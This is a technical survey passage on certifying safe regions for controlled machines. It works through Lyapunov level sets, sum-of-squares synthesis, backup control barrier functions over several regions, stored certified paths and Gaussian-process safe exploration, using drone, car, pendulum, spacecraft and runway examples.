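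Suppose a drone must stay within 1 metre of the middle of a corridor. Let $x$ be its distance from the middle in metres and $v$ its sideways speed in metres per second. Its motors can accelerate it at up to 1.5 metres per second squared to either side. The engineer first chooses an *equilibrium*, a state in which the system can rest. Here the equilibrium is hovering in the middle, with $x=0$ and $v=0$.

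The next step is a controller that returns the drone to this state:

$$u=-x-2v .$$

The first term pulls the drone back like a spring, and the other resists its motion like a shock absorber. For this controller, a suitable Lyapunov function is

$$V=3x^2+2xv+v^2,\qquad \dot V=-2x^2-2v^2,$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes. $V$ is zero at rest in the middle and positive everywhere else, and it always falls until the drone gets there. The drone therefore can't leave a *level set*, the set of states where $V\le\ell$, as long as its motors can deliver the acceleration that the controller demands.

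The engineer then looks for the largest level $\ell$ that respects every limit.

| Quantity | Largest value where $V\le\ell$ | Limit | Condition on $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the middle | $\sqrt{\ell/2}$ | 1 m | $\ell\le 2$ |
| Acceleration demanded | $\sqrt{4.5\,\ell}$ | 1.5 m/s² | $\ell\le 0.5$ |

The motors impose the tighter limit, so the certified level is 0.5. The resulting ellipse extends half a metre to either side of the middle and includes speeds of up to about 0.87 metres per second. An engineer who forgot the motors would choose a level of 2 and claim a set with four times the area. In part of that set, the controller would command up to twice the acceleration the motors can produce, and the proof would no longer hold.

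The drone also stays inside the ellipse when gusts accelerate it by up to about 0.27 metres per second squared, because $V$ still falls everywhere on the ellipse's edge.

The certificate is conservative. It proves that the drone is safe inside the ellipse but does not determine whether states outside it are safe. For example, a drone 0.3 metres from the middle and moving outwards at 0.4 metres per second can stop within about 5 centimetres and is still 70 centimetres from the limit. The certificate does not cover this state because $V$ is 0.67 there. The braking formula gives the exact viability kernel for this small problem, and the ellipse covers only about 17% of the kernel's area.

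### Larger sets from sums of squares

One way to enlarge a certified set is to let a computer design a more complicated function and controller. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small safe region, called a backup set, and a backup controller that keeps the system there. A program then searches for a larger set from which a new controller brings the system into the backup set within a fixed time.

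The program needs to prove that certain polynomials are never negative. This is hard to check directly, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as $(x-v)^2+x^2$, clearly can't be negative. Computers can search for such sums efficiently. To show that a polynomial $p$ is nonnegative wherever $V\le\gamma$, it is enough to find a sum of squares $s$ for which

$$p+s\,(V-\gamma)$$

is also a sum of squares. Where $V\le\gamma$, the added term is zero or negative, so $p$ itself can't be negative there.

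The function $V(t,x)$ now depends on time as well as on the state, and the program treats the states where $V\le\gamma$ as a set that changes over the fixed period. It looks for a function and a controller that meet these conditions:

- $V$ never rises along the system's path while the system is in the set.
- The controller respects the input limits throughout the set.
- At the end of the period, the set lies inside the old backup set.
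- At the start, the set lies inside the constraint set and contains the whole old backup set.
- At every later moment, the set lies inside the starting set.

The starting set is then a larger backup set. From any state in it, the new controller takes the system into the old backup set without leaving the larger set, and the old controller takes over from there.

The search involves products of unknown quantities, so the program cannot solve for all of them at once. Instead, it alternates between holding $V$ fixed while searching for the controller and the largest workable $\gamma$, and holding those fixed while improving $V$. Every completed step gives a valid certificate, but the process may settle on a set that is not the largest possible.

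In the simpler of their two examples, Chun and colleagues control a vehicle that moves along a line and must not cross position zero. Its acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1, and the main controller always pushes it towards the boundary at full strength. The original backup controller does the opposite, and the original backup set contains the states where

$$-x-2-\tfrac12(v+1)^2\ge 0 .$$

Under full reverse, the left side grows by exactly 1 per second, so the vehicle never leaves this set. But it keeps accelerating away from the boundary and never stops, so the set is impractical as a place to wait even though it passes the mathematical test.

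This backup set is also restrictive. A vehicle approaching the boundary at a speed of 1 can brake within a distance of 0.5, but with this set and a two-second simulation of the backup controller, an engineer could certify the vehicle only if it were at least 2 from the boundary. Chun and colleagues obtained a noticeably larger certified set with a degree-six polynomial for $V$, so the main controller could act for longer before the safety layer intervened.

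The other example models a quadcopter's horizontal motion with four variables. The craft must stay within 1.7 metres of its hovering point, below 0.8 metres per second and within 15 degrees of level. The initial backup set is a Lyapunov level set, like the ellipse for the drone in the corridor. The enlarged set again looks noticeably larger than the initial one, but the main controller kept control only slightly longer. Chun and colleagues plot the gains but give no volumes, so it is hard to judge whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

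The proof covers only the polynomial model. Replacing the sine of the roll angle with a cubic polynomial changes its value by only about two millionths at 15 degrees. Ignoring the quadcopter's vertical motion is a much larger simplification.

This method avoids the enormous grids of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but it also needs a lot of computation as the number of variables grows. With twelve variables, a sum of squares of degree six combines up to 455 basic terms, so the computer has to search over 455-by-455 matrices. For larger systems, Chun and colleagues plan to use a more restricted kind of sum, which usually reduces the computation but can miss some valid certificates.

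### Several small regions instead of one large one

The engineer can also reuse the drone's ellipse at other points across the corridor. Because the drone moves the same way everywhere, the engineer can shift the equilibrium, controller and Lyapunov function together without a new proof, as long as the shifted ellipse stays within the limits. With hovering points at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 metres, the three ellipses together cover about 42% of the viability kernel, compared with 17% for one.

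Certifying a single set of that size would require a more complex function or a different controller. A gentler controller would widen the ellipse because it demands less acceleration at a given distance, but a steady wind would then push the drone further from its hovering point. A simple quadratic function is often enough near an equilibrium, where most systems behave almost linearly. Further away, the linear approximation gets worse and the motors are more likely to reach their limits. One ellipse also fits badly into a space such as an L-shaped room, where two could cover both arms.

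*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for combining small sets and tests the idea on two simulated spacecraft. One must keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction to protect itself from the Sun. The paper certifies five regions for it, one centred on that direction and four tilted 40 degrees away. With all five, the spacecraft could follow a path up to the edge of the permitted range, which it could not do with a single region.

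The other spacecraft flies close to the asteroid Bennu. It has to avoid a debris field and stay within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre, but its engine can accelerate it by only a quarter of a millimetre per second squared. Ong and colleagues certified level sets around four circular orbits, choosing each level so that the engine never reached its limit inside the set. The desired orbit was an ellipse between 450 and 1,150 metres from the centre. The spacecraft could not get close to this orbit using one level set, but it came closer using all four. When they also allowed states from which a backup controller could reach one of the sets, the spacecraft followed the orbit for much of the mission.

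Separate certificates are also easier to maintain. If someone parks a trolley in the corridor, the engineer has to withdraw only the ellipses that overlap it. With a single large certificate, the engineer would have to redo the calculation even for the parts of the corridor that had not changed. Moving between regions at run time is a separate problem, because their backup controllers may call for different actions where the regions overlap.

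### Missing and mistaken regions

People who write the list can leave out a good region or include a bad one. Leaving out a good region usually restricts the agent more than necessary. It turns back from states it could safely have entered, or travels past a suitable place to reach a listed one further away. In an emergency, the omission can be more serious. If the listed airports are all out of gliding range, an autopilot without the river on its list has nowhere to aim for, even though landing there might save everyone aboard.

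Including a bad region does more damage because the mistake spreads to other states. If somebody wrongly lists state 4 in the ten-state example, the growing algorithm also adds M, which has a move to 4, and L, which has a move to M, so it reports nine recoverable states instead of six. An agent in L that follows its recovery plan will then go through M to 4 and fail, when it could have survived by moving back and forth between L and M.

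The agent may also choose bad regions more often than it would by chance. If one of twenty listed regions is bad, a random choice would be wrong 5% of the time. But agents usually head for the region that looks easiest to reach, and the mistake that got a bad region listed can also make it look easy to reach. For example, on a map that omits power lines, a field crossed by them looks like an ideal landing site.

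It is reasonable to require more evidence to add a region than to remove one. Many entries also need an expiry date because snow can cover a car park and an airport can close for the night.

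## Enforcing recovery to any of several regions with control barrier functions

Even with a list of certified regions, a machine can end up in a place from which it can reach none of them. To prevent this, engineers use a *safety filter*, which sits between the main controller and the motors and checks each command while the machine is running. The filter passes on commands that keep recovery possible and changes the others as little as it can. Many filters rely on a *control barrier function*, which turns the requirement to stay inside a set into a limit on the command at each moment. The method is well established for one region. With several, the mathematics becomes difficult at the points where two regions are equally good, and researchers disagree about what to do there.

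### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h$ is nonnegative exactly on the set in which the system has to stay. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\kappa\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ when the system is in state $x$ and receives the input $u$, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Deep inside the set, $h$ is large and the input may lower it quickly. On the boundary, $h$ is zero and the input may not lower it at all. Under this condition $h$ shrinks no faster than $e^{-\kappa t}$, so it can approach zero but never crosses it. For $h$ to qualify as a control barrier function, some input within the machine's limits must satisfy the condition at every state in the set. Textbook definitions replace $\kappa h$ with any increasing function $\alpha(h)$ that is zero at zero.

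If the main controller proposes the input $u_d$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u\in U}\;\|u-u_d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\kappa\,h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of available inputs. In most machine models $\dot h$ depends linearly on the input, which makes this a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly.

The car driving towards a wall is a simple case. Its room to spare after full braking, $h=p-v^2/(2a)$, is a control barrier function. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, $h$ changes at the rate $-v-vu/a$, and the condition becomes

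$$u\le a\Big(\frac{\kappa h}{v}-1\Big).$$

The table gives this limit, with $\kappa=1$, for a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared.

| Distance from the wall (m) | Room to spare, $h$ (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 8 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 |
| 30 | 5 | −6 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 |

If the main controller's command is to coast when the car is 35 metres from the wall, the filter brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead. A command to brake at 5 passes through unchanged. With a larger $\kappa$, the filter starts braking later and brakes harder. At $\kappa=4$, the car could coast until it was 30 metres from the wall.

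The distance to the wall alone would not work as $h$. It changes at the rate $-v$ whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) warn in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that engineers often use barrier filters without a function that meets the full definition. The engineers tune such a filter until it works in their test cases, but have no guarantee that it will work in any other case.

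### Simulating a backup controller

Few machines have a formula as simple as the car's. For other machines, engineers can build a control barrier function from the test described earlier, in which a computer simulates a fixed backup controller from the current state for a fixed time $T$.

Let $\varphi(\tau,x)$ be the simulated state after time $\tau$, and let $c$ and $g$ again be the functions that are nonnegative on the constraint set and on the safe region. The state passes the test if the following function is nonnegative:

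$$H(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}c(\varphi(\tau,x)),\;\;g(\varphi(T,x))\Big\}.$$

$H$ is the smallest margin along the path. It resembles the value function $W$ from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but uses one fixed controller instead of searching over all control signals. The path only has to be in the region at time $T$, because the backup controller keeps the machine there if it arrives earlier.

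As long as $H$ is nonnegative, the filter permits at least the backup input. Applying this input moves the machine along the path that the computer has just simulated. The later points on that path stay where they were, so their margins do not shrink, and the endpoint moves but remains within the safe region. Chen and colleagues prove this, assuming that the backup controller satisfies the barrier condition inside the region itself.

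For any other input, the filter must calculate how the whole path would shift. It does this by simulating a matrix of sensitivities alongside the path, which adds 256 numbers to the simulation of a model with 16 variables. It then imposes one constraint on the input for each sampled point and another for the endpoint.

The size of the safe set depends on how good the fixed backup controller is. Chen and colleagues tested a three-variable car model that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the middle of its lane and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. Their first backup controller gave a noticeably smaller set than Hamilton–Jacobi reachability but a larger one than a fourth-degree sum of squares. When they made the controller slow to a stop and steer more aggressively, the set became almost identical to the Hamilton–Jacobi one. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026)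 adds some flexibility by letting one controller bring the machine to the region and another hold it there. An engineer can then use an aggressive manoeuvre to reach the region without having to prove that it also keeps the machine there.

The Hamilton–Jacobi calculation for the car took 37 seconds in advance and then half a millisecond per step. The backup method needed no calculation in advance and took about 5 milliseconds per step. For a quadrotor model with 16 variables, which is far too many for a grid, the backup method took about 33 milliseconds per step, fast enough for 30 corrections a second. Most of this time was spent solving the quadratic program rather than running the simulation, because every sampled point adds a constraint.

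### Gaps between samples and errors in the model

Since the computer checks only sampled points, a path could clip an obstacle between two of them. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the samples are that far apart, the car is never more than 1 metre from a sampled position, so requiring a margin of 1 metre at every sample covers the gaps. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, use the general form of this margin,

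$$\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\,T_s\,l_\varphi\,l_s,$$

where $T_s$ is the time between samples, $l_\varphi$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change under the backup controller, and $l_s$ is the most that $c$ can change per unit of change in the state. Without the margin, they can guarantee only that a system which slips out of the set is back inside within one sampling interval.

A sampling margin cannot make up for a wrong model. If the filter assumes the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared but they deliver only 4 on an icy road, it will calculate that a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second can stop with 5 metres to spare, when the car actually needs 50 metres to stop. The computed margin will shrink as the car fails to slow down as predicted, but by then the filter is already braking as hard as it can.

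A deliberate opponent causes similar problems. Chen and colleagues simulated an aeroplane that avoids another by turning away as sharply as possible. This simple backup controller gave nearly the same danger zone as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but only because they assumed that the other aeroplane would hold its course. They acknowledge that the method handles malicious disturbances poorly. Researchers are developing versions for uncertain models, as in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), but allowing for the worst case shrinks the certified set.

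### Taking the maximum over regions

With several safe regions, the engineer supplies a function $g_i$ and a backup controller for each. The computer simulates every backup controller from the current state, which gives a margin $H_i$ for each region. The margin for the whole list is the best of these:

$$H(x)=\max_i\,H_i(x).$$

$H$ is nonnegative whenever at least one backup controller would succeed, so it describes the separate certified sets put together.

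The maximum is difficult to use as a barrier function because it can have corners where two of the functions are equal. Suppose a robot on a straight track may be anywhere between 0 and 6 metres, or anywhere between 4 and 10. Near the overlap, the margins are $h_1=6-x$ and $h_2=x-4$, which are equal at 5 metres. As the robot moves right, the larger margin falls until that point and then rises. It has no single slope there, so $\dot h$ in the barrier condition has no single value. A filter that always enforces the condition for the larger function may also change its command abruptly when the state crosses such a point, and may do so many times a second if the new command pushes the machine back across.

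Each $H_i$ has corners too, because it is a minimum. These are usually handled by enforcing the barrier condition at every sampled point of the path. Rabiee and Hoagg point out that this is stricter than necessary, but it still fits the requirement that the machine stay clear of failure at all of these points. With a maximum, only one region has to stay within reach, so enforcing the condition for all of them would remove the freedom that the extra regions were meant to give.

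An older theory of barrier functions with corners compromises by enforcing the condition for every function that ties for the maximum. Jiang and Clark, in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which even this is too restrictive. A point robot in a plane, with full control of its velocity, must get past a lens-shaped obstacle to reach its goal. One barrier function describes a set that passes below the obstacle, and the other a set that passes above it. The robot is at the obstacle's near tip, where both functions are zero. To stay in the lower set, it must move down at least as fast as it moves forward, and to stay in the upper set, it must move up at least as fast as it moves forward. Together, the two conditions forbid any forward movement, so the robot stops permanently, even though it could have passed the obstacle on either side.

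### Switching between barrier functions

Jiang and Clark's own controller enforces one function at a time, so the robot at the tip takes one side and carries on. A controller that switches between functions might switch infinitely often in a finite time, and the usual safety proofs would then no longer apply. Jiang and Clark offer two rules that prevent this.

Under the first rule, the controller abandons a function only when no available input satisfies its condition with any margin, and it switches only to a function whose condition some input satisfies by a fixed margin. Under the second, it abandons a function when the function's value falls to zero, and it switches only to one whose value is at least a fixed positive number. In both cases, a margin of known size must fall to zero before the next switch. Because the system's speed is limited, this takes some minimum time, so the number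 of switches in any finite period is finite.

The first rule permits more combinations, because at each state only one of the available functions needs a workable input, but it is much harder to verify. Jiang and Clark used sums of squares to check three overlapping circular sets, which took 463 seconds for the first rule and about 1 second for the second. When they moved the circles further apart, the time for the first rule fell to 76 seconds and the time for the second hardly changed. They suggest trying the second rule's check first and using the first rule's check if that fails.

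Both checks can be faster than using one complicated function. To keep a robot out of a square, Jiang and Clark used four straight-line boundaries, one for each side. The first rule's check took 49 seconds and the second's took 0.03 seconds. A single sixth-degree polynomial took 160 seconds and covered fewer safe states. So far, their method works only for functions whose rate of change depends directly on the input, which rules out using plain distance as the function when the input controls acceleration.

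These rules do not account for where a human operator is trying to go. Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023), in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a neural network to choose among three backup controllers for a tracked robot that a person was driving near a traffic cone. One controller turned the robot away from the cone and drove forwards, one drove it directly away from the cone without turning, and one turned it towards the cone and reversed. The network's inputs were the last three-quarters of a second of the robot's motion, the driver's commands and the safety margin. The training data were about 19,000 points that the driver had labelled with the preferred controller by pressing buttons, and the network's choices came to match these labels 97% of the time.

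A wrong guess by the network need not be dangerous, because the filter can check before each switch that the constraints for the new backup controller hold in the current state. The robot can therefore change controllers only where their certified sets overlap. In the tests, some single backup controllers prevented the driver from reaching the goal, while the switching system never did. The tests used one robot and stationary obstacles, and the model assumed that the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly.

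### Rounding off the corners

Rabiee and Hoagg replace the maximum with a smooth function that nearly equals it. For $N$ values $z_1,\dots,z_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{softmax}_k(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\frac1k\log\sum_{i=1}^N e^{kz_i}-\frac{\log N}{k},$$

where $k$ sets how sharp the rounded corner is. The result is never above the true maximum, so rounding cannot make an unsafe state look safe. It is exact when all the values tie, and falls short by at most $(\log N)/k$, which happens when one value is far above the rest. A similar smooth minimum replaces the minimum over the sampled points. The filter then needs only one constraint, however many regions and samples there are. A large $k$ wastes less of the certified set but makes the slope change more suddenly near a tie, which can make the command jerky.

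They test this on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The angle is 0 when the pendulum is upright and $\pm\pi$ when it hangs straight down, which is the limit of the constraint set. The motor can exert a torque of up to 1.5, in units where gravity exerts at most 1. The main controller outputs zero torque, so the filter must keep the pendulum safe with as little torque as possible.

Rabiee and Hoagg tested a single backup controller aimed at the upright position by starting the pendulum at rest at −2.7 radians, about 25 degrees from hanging straight down. This state was outside the certified set, so the machine applied only the backup input, and the pendulum left the constraint set. A longer simulation would not have helped, because they had already extended it to 15 seconds and the certified set stopped growing beyond that.

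They then used three backup controllers, aimed at 0, $\pi/2$ and $-\pi/2$, and simulated each for 5 seconds instead of 15 to keep the amount of computation similar. The certified set was larger than with the single 15-second simulation, and the pendulum stayed within its limits from the same start at −2.7 radians.

In the example, the printed formula for the two side controllers gives no torque at $\pm\pi/2$, where the pendulum is horizontal and gravity's torque is greatest. Holding it there takes a constant torque of 1, two-thirds of the motor's maximum, so a working version has to add that torque to the formula. The side regions are also so small that their functions never exceed 0.025. With three regions and Rabiee and Hoagg's value of $k=50$, the smooth maximum can be 0.022 below the true maximum, which is nearly all of that 0.025.

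### Why averaging two backup inputs can fail

Near the edge of the certified set, Rabiee and Hoagg's controller gradually replaces the filter's output with the backup input. With several backup controllers, it still needs a single backup input, and averaging theirs can be dangerous. Suppose an aeroplane is moving down a runway at 60 metres per second with 600 metres left. It takes off at 75 metres per second, accelerates at up to 1.8 metres per second squared and brakes at up to 3.2. Stopping and taking off would each need 562.5 metres, so the pilot can safely do either. The average of full thrust and full braking is a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the aeroplane would roll off the end of the runway at more than 50 metres per second.

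One of the two ways Rabiee and Hoagg avoid this is to weight each backup input by how far its margin exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, so that an option loses influence as its margin shrinks. If the aeroplane's margins were measured in metres of spare runway and the threshold were zero, the take-off margin would reach zero first, because the average input is closer to braking. The aeroplane would then brake fully and stop about 25 metres before the end of the runway.

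The weights alone are not enough to prove safety in general, so the proof relies on a second rule. The controller averages only while some backup controller has a margin above $\varepsilon$. When the best margin falls to $\varepsilon$, it picks one backup controller that still has this margin and follows it alone until the state is back at the threshold. That backup controller could recover the machine by itself from the state where it took over, so it does not matter where the averaging was leading. However, the command can jump when the controller commits to one backup controller, if more than one was available.

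### SafeSpace's auxiliary variable

In *SafeSpace*, Ong and colleagues keep the exact maximum and avoid switching altogether. They enforce a condition for every function but let the filter loosen the ones that do not matter at the moment:

$$\dot h_i(x,u)\ge-\kappa\,h_i(x)-\omega\,\rho\big(h_i(x)-h(x)\big)\quad\text{for every }i.$$

Here $h$ is the largest of the $h_i$, and $\rho$ is a function that is zero at zero and positive everywhere else. The *auxiliary variable* $\omega\ge0$ is an extra number that the filter chooses together with the input, by minimising

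$$\|u-u_d\|^2+C\,\omega^2 ,$$

where $C$ is a positive weight. For a function that equals the maximum, $\rho$ is zero and the condition applies in full. For any function below the maximum, the filter can loosen the condition as much as it needs to by raising $\omega$.

On the straight track, a robot at 6 metres is on the edge of the first interval, and the first condition alone would stop it from moving further. But $h_2$ is 2 there and $h_1$ is 0, so the filter can loosen the first condition and let the robot continue into the second interval. At 5 metres, the functions are equal, so both conditions apply in full. Since each function equals 1 there, the conditions allow a speed of up to $\kappa$ in either direction, and the robot can move past this point too.

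At the tip of Jiang and Clark's obstacle, this filter stops the robot, as a filter based on the older theory does, because both functions equal zero there and neither condition can be relaxed. A filter that uses only the smooth maximum also stops it there. No command that varies continuously with the robot's position can avoid the problem entirely, because the robot passes above the obstacle from some positions and below it from others, and somewhere in between it must do neither. This may matter little in practice, since a small nudge to one side frees the robot, but it is a drawback for engineers who choose a continuous filter for its smoothness.

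The runway is a more serious case, because the aeroplane cannot stop and wait. Ong and colleagues prove that their filter works if the functions are *conjunctively compatible*, meaning that at every state in the combined set, a single available input satisfies the original conditions for all the functions that are nonnegative there. They add that it would be enough to check only the functions equal to $h$. The aeroplane fails even this easier test. With 600 metres left, stopping and taking off tie, each with 37.5 metres to spare. For $\kappa=1$, the condition for stopping requires braking at 1.2 metres per second squared or more, while the condition for taking off requires acceleration of at least 0.68. No input satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution, even though either choice alone would be safe.

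Switching avoids this conflict because the controller only has to follow the option it has chosen. Pilots similarly work out a decision speed before take-off. If something goes wrong below that speed, they stop, and above it they continue. Machines that often have to choose between opposite manoeuvres at speed seem to need some form of commitment. Where regions overlap widely and the machine can slow down in the overlap, SafeSpace's approach is simpler and gives smoother motion.

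### The $r$-th largest value

The same construction can keep several regions within reach at once. The $r$-th largest of the values $h_1,\dots,h_p$ is nonnegative exactly when at least $r$ of them are. It is the maximum when $r=1$ and the minimum when $r=p$. The loosened conditions stay the same, with $h$ now standing for the $r$-th largest value.

*Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* already used this sorting, but with a fixed amount of loosening instead of the variable $\omega$. That version works only if, throughout the combined set, some input satisfies the conditions for all $p$ functions, including those for regions far out of reach. With $\omega$, the filter can always loosen the conditions for those regions enough that only the conditions for regions within reach have to be compatible.

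Sorting can also be nested. A list of backup controllers needs a maximum over regions of a minimum over the points on each path, and SafeSpace enforces one loosened condition for every point on every path. Five regions, each with 50 sampled points and an endpoint condition, produce 255 constraints per step, compared with one in Rabiee and Hoagg's method. Merging the small regions first and then simulating a single backup controller for the merged region would require fewer constraints. But the only controller available for the merged region is the filter itself, whose output can have kinks, and the sensitivity calculation needs a smooth controller.

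### Two spacecraft

Ong and colleagues used this filter for the two spacecraft described earlier, which had more freedom with several certified regions than with one. The spacecraft that has to shield itself from the Sun can apply torque about only two of its three axes. Its main controller followed a path that repeatedly crossed the 80-degree limit, so the filter had to let the spacecraft reach the limit but not cross it.

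The example of a spacecraft near the asteroid Bennu compares four filters, which use either one certified set or four, each with and without simulated backup paths. All four filters kept the spacecraft out of the debris field and within its thrust limit. Adding simulated paths into the single set let the spacecraft follow the desired orbit better than that set alone did, but simulated paths into all four sets worked best.

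The simulated backup paths ran for 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Gravity near Bennu is so weak that a circular orbit 800 metres from its centre takes about 18 hours, so the filter's predictions covered less than a tenth of that period.

These results show that combining the regions gives the spacecraft more freedom, but Ong and colleagues give no tracking errors or computing times to show how much. They also do not report checking the compatibility condition for either spacecraft. SafeSpace assumes that a path that is safe at the sampled times is also safe between them, whereas Rabiee and Hoagg add a margin for those gaps.

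### Storing certified paths

A longer simulation can reach a safe region from further away, but the machine has to rerun it at every step. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) extends the reach of a short simulation by storing the results of earlier ones. The computer follows a backup path and places *balls* around points along it, each containing all states within a certain distance of its point. It chooses their sizes so that the backup controller carries every state in one ball into the next and keeps it close to the path on the way. The last ball lies inside the original safe region or inside a ball stored earlier.

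A state in any stored ball therefore has a guaranteed route to the safe region, leading from ball to ball. Later simulated paths only have to end in a stored ball, even though reaching the safe region may take far longer than the simulation.

At regular intervals, the computer predicts where the main controller will take the machine and looks for places from which the simulated backup path would end outside the stored balls. It extends each such path until it meets a stored ball or the safe region, and adds the new chain of balls only if every condition holds. Adding a chain never removes an existing one, so the certified set can only grow.

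Uzun and Daş tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor starts at rest at a height of 11 metres and has to descend to a goal at height 0 inside a slot one metre wide. Its only safe region is a hover at 12 metres, above the slot, so its way back gets longer as it descends.

| Filter | Simulated time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
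| Standard backup filter | 5 | stops at 8.64 m |
| Standard backup filter | 7.5 | stops at 5.04 m |
| Standard backup filter | 10 | reaches the goal |
| With stored balls | 5 | reaches the goal |

The computer added chains three times, lowering the height at which the quadrotor could safely be at rest from 8.64 metres to 5.33, then to 2.36, and finally to just below the goal. By the end, the computer had stored 6,229 balls.

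The saving in computing time was modest. Simulating 5 seconds instead of 10 cut the simulation time per step from 2.5 milliseconds to 1.2, but the stored balls added up to 0.5 milliseconds to the rest of the calculation, offsetting a good part of the saving. The method should save more time where the way back is much longer than the simulation, or where simulating the machine takes a lot of computation. However, the number of balls grows with the ground covered, and Uzun and Daş leave limiting it to future work.

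Mathematically, each ball acts as another safe region. The filter takes the maximum over all 6,229 balls and the original hover, and loosens the conditions for those below the maximum, much as SafeSpace does. The runway conflict cannot arise here because all the balls share one backup controller, whose input satisfies every condition at once. Sharing one controller is also the method's main restriction, since every chain leads to the same hover. A designer could presumably store a separate family of chains for each of several real destinations, but where the families met, their controllers could again give opposite inputs.

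Stored chains also depend on the model and the map staying correct. If an obstacle blocked part of the slot, the computer would have to discard the balls that touch it and every ball whose route to safety runs through them. The simulated quadrotor flew without wind, and the proof covers only motion that follows the model exactly.

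## Extending the safe regions by cautious exploration

Uzun and Daş's simulated quadrotor could enlarge its certified set by calculation alone because its computer already had the positions of the walls. An agent on unfamiliar ground has to take measurements to learn which states belong to the failure set, and it can measure only where it can safely go. In cautious exploration, the agent therefore starts with a small certified set, measures inside it, uses the results to certify a few states just outside, and repeats the process from the larger set.

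### Predicting safety before a visit

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* gives an algorithm of this kind, called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each of its moves leads, but it doesn't know the value $r(s)$ of some safety feature at each state $s$, such as how much more weight the ground could bear. A state is a failure if $r(s)$ is below a threshold $h$. Because only the safety feature is unknown, planning is much easier than in Moldovan and Abbeel's problem, where the agent was unsure where its moves would lead.

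The agent can predict the feature at a place it has not visited only if nearby places tend to have similar values. A *Gaussian process* turns this idea into probabilities. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any list of states follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* $k(s,s')$ gives the covariance between the values at two states, which usually shrinks as the states get further apart. Suppose the agent has measured the values $\mathbf y$ at $n$ states, with noise of variance $\lambda^2$, and that the expected value before any measurement was zero. Its prediction at any state $s$ then has the mean and variance

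$$\mu_n(s)=\mathbf k_n(s)^{\top}(\mathbf K_n+\lambda^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(s)=k(s,s)-\mathbf k_n(s)^{\top}(\mathbf K_n+\lambda^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k_n(s).$$

The matrix $\mathbf K_n$ holds the covariances among the measured states, and the vector $\mathbf k_n(s)$ holds those between $s$ and the measured states. The variance is small near a measured state and returns to its original size far from all of them.

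The agent uses this prediction to form a confidence interval that extends $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations to each side of the mean, where the designer chooses $\beta$. The lower bound $l(s)$ is a cautious estimate of the feature, and the upper bound $u(s)$ is an optimistic one. The agent never lets $l$ fall or $u$ rise as it takes more measurements, so its certified set cannot shrink.

### Three tests for a new state

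Let $\hat S_{t-1}$ be the certified set before round $t$. A new state has to pass three tests to join it.

The safety test assumes that the feature changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$. A state passes if some certified state has enough margin to cover the distance between them:

$$S_t=\{s:\; l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\ \text{ for some } s'\in\hat S_{t-1}\}.$$

In practice $L$ is hard to estimate, so the experiments use the Gaussian process directly and pass any state where $l_t(s)\ge h$.

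The *reachability operator* $R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})$ gives the certified set plus every state that one move from it leads to. The *return operator* $R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$ gives the certified set plus every state in $S_t$ with a move into it. Repeating the return operator until nothing changes also picks up longer ways back, and $\bar R^{\text{ret}}$ stands for the result. This repetition is the growing algorithm for recoverable sets, with the certified set as the target and only states that passed the safety test available on the way. The new certified set is

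$$\hat S_t=S_t\,\cap\,R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\,\cap\,\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1}).$$

The agent then drives to the *expander* with the widest interval and takes a measurement there. An expander is a certified state where a reading as high as $u$ would let the agent certify a new state.

### Two rounds on a line of squares

Suppose six squares lie in a row, one metre apart, and a rover starts on square 3, the only certified one. It can move one square left or right, except that it cannot climb the ledge from square 2 back up to square 3. The ground at a square gives way if the feature there is below 0. The rover's prior for the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 at every square, with a correlation of $e^{-d^2/18}$ between squares $d$ metres apart. Its readings are exact, and its intervals extend two standard deviations to each side of the mean.

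In the first round, the rover measures square 3 and reads 2. Square 4 has a correlation of .946 with square 3, so its expected value is $.946\times2=1.89$. The standard deviation there is $2\sqrt{1-.946^2}=0.65$, which gives a lower bound of 0.59. Square 4 passes the safety test, and the rover can drive there and back. In the second round, it measures square 4 and reads 2.1.

| Square | Lower bound, round 1 | Result | Lower bound, round 2 | Result |
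|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.79 | may be unsafe | −0.21 | may be unsafe |
| 2 | 0.59 | no way back | 1.13 | no way back |
| 3 | 2.00 | certified | 2.00 | certified |
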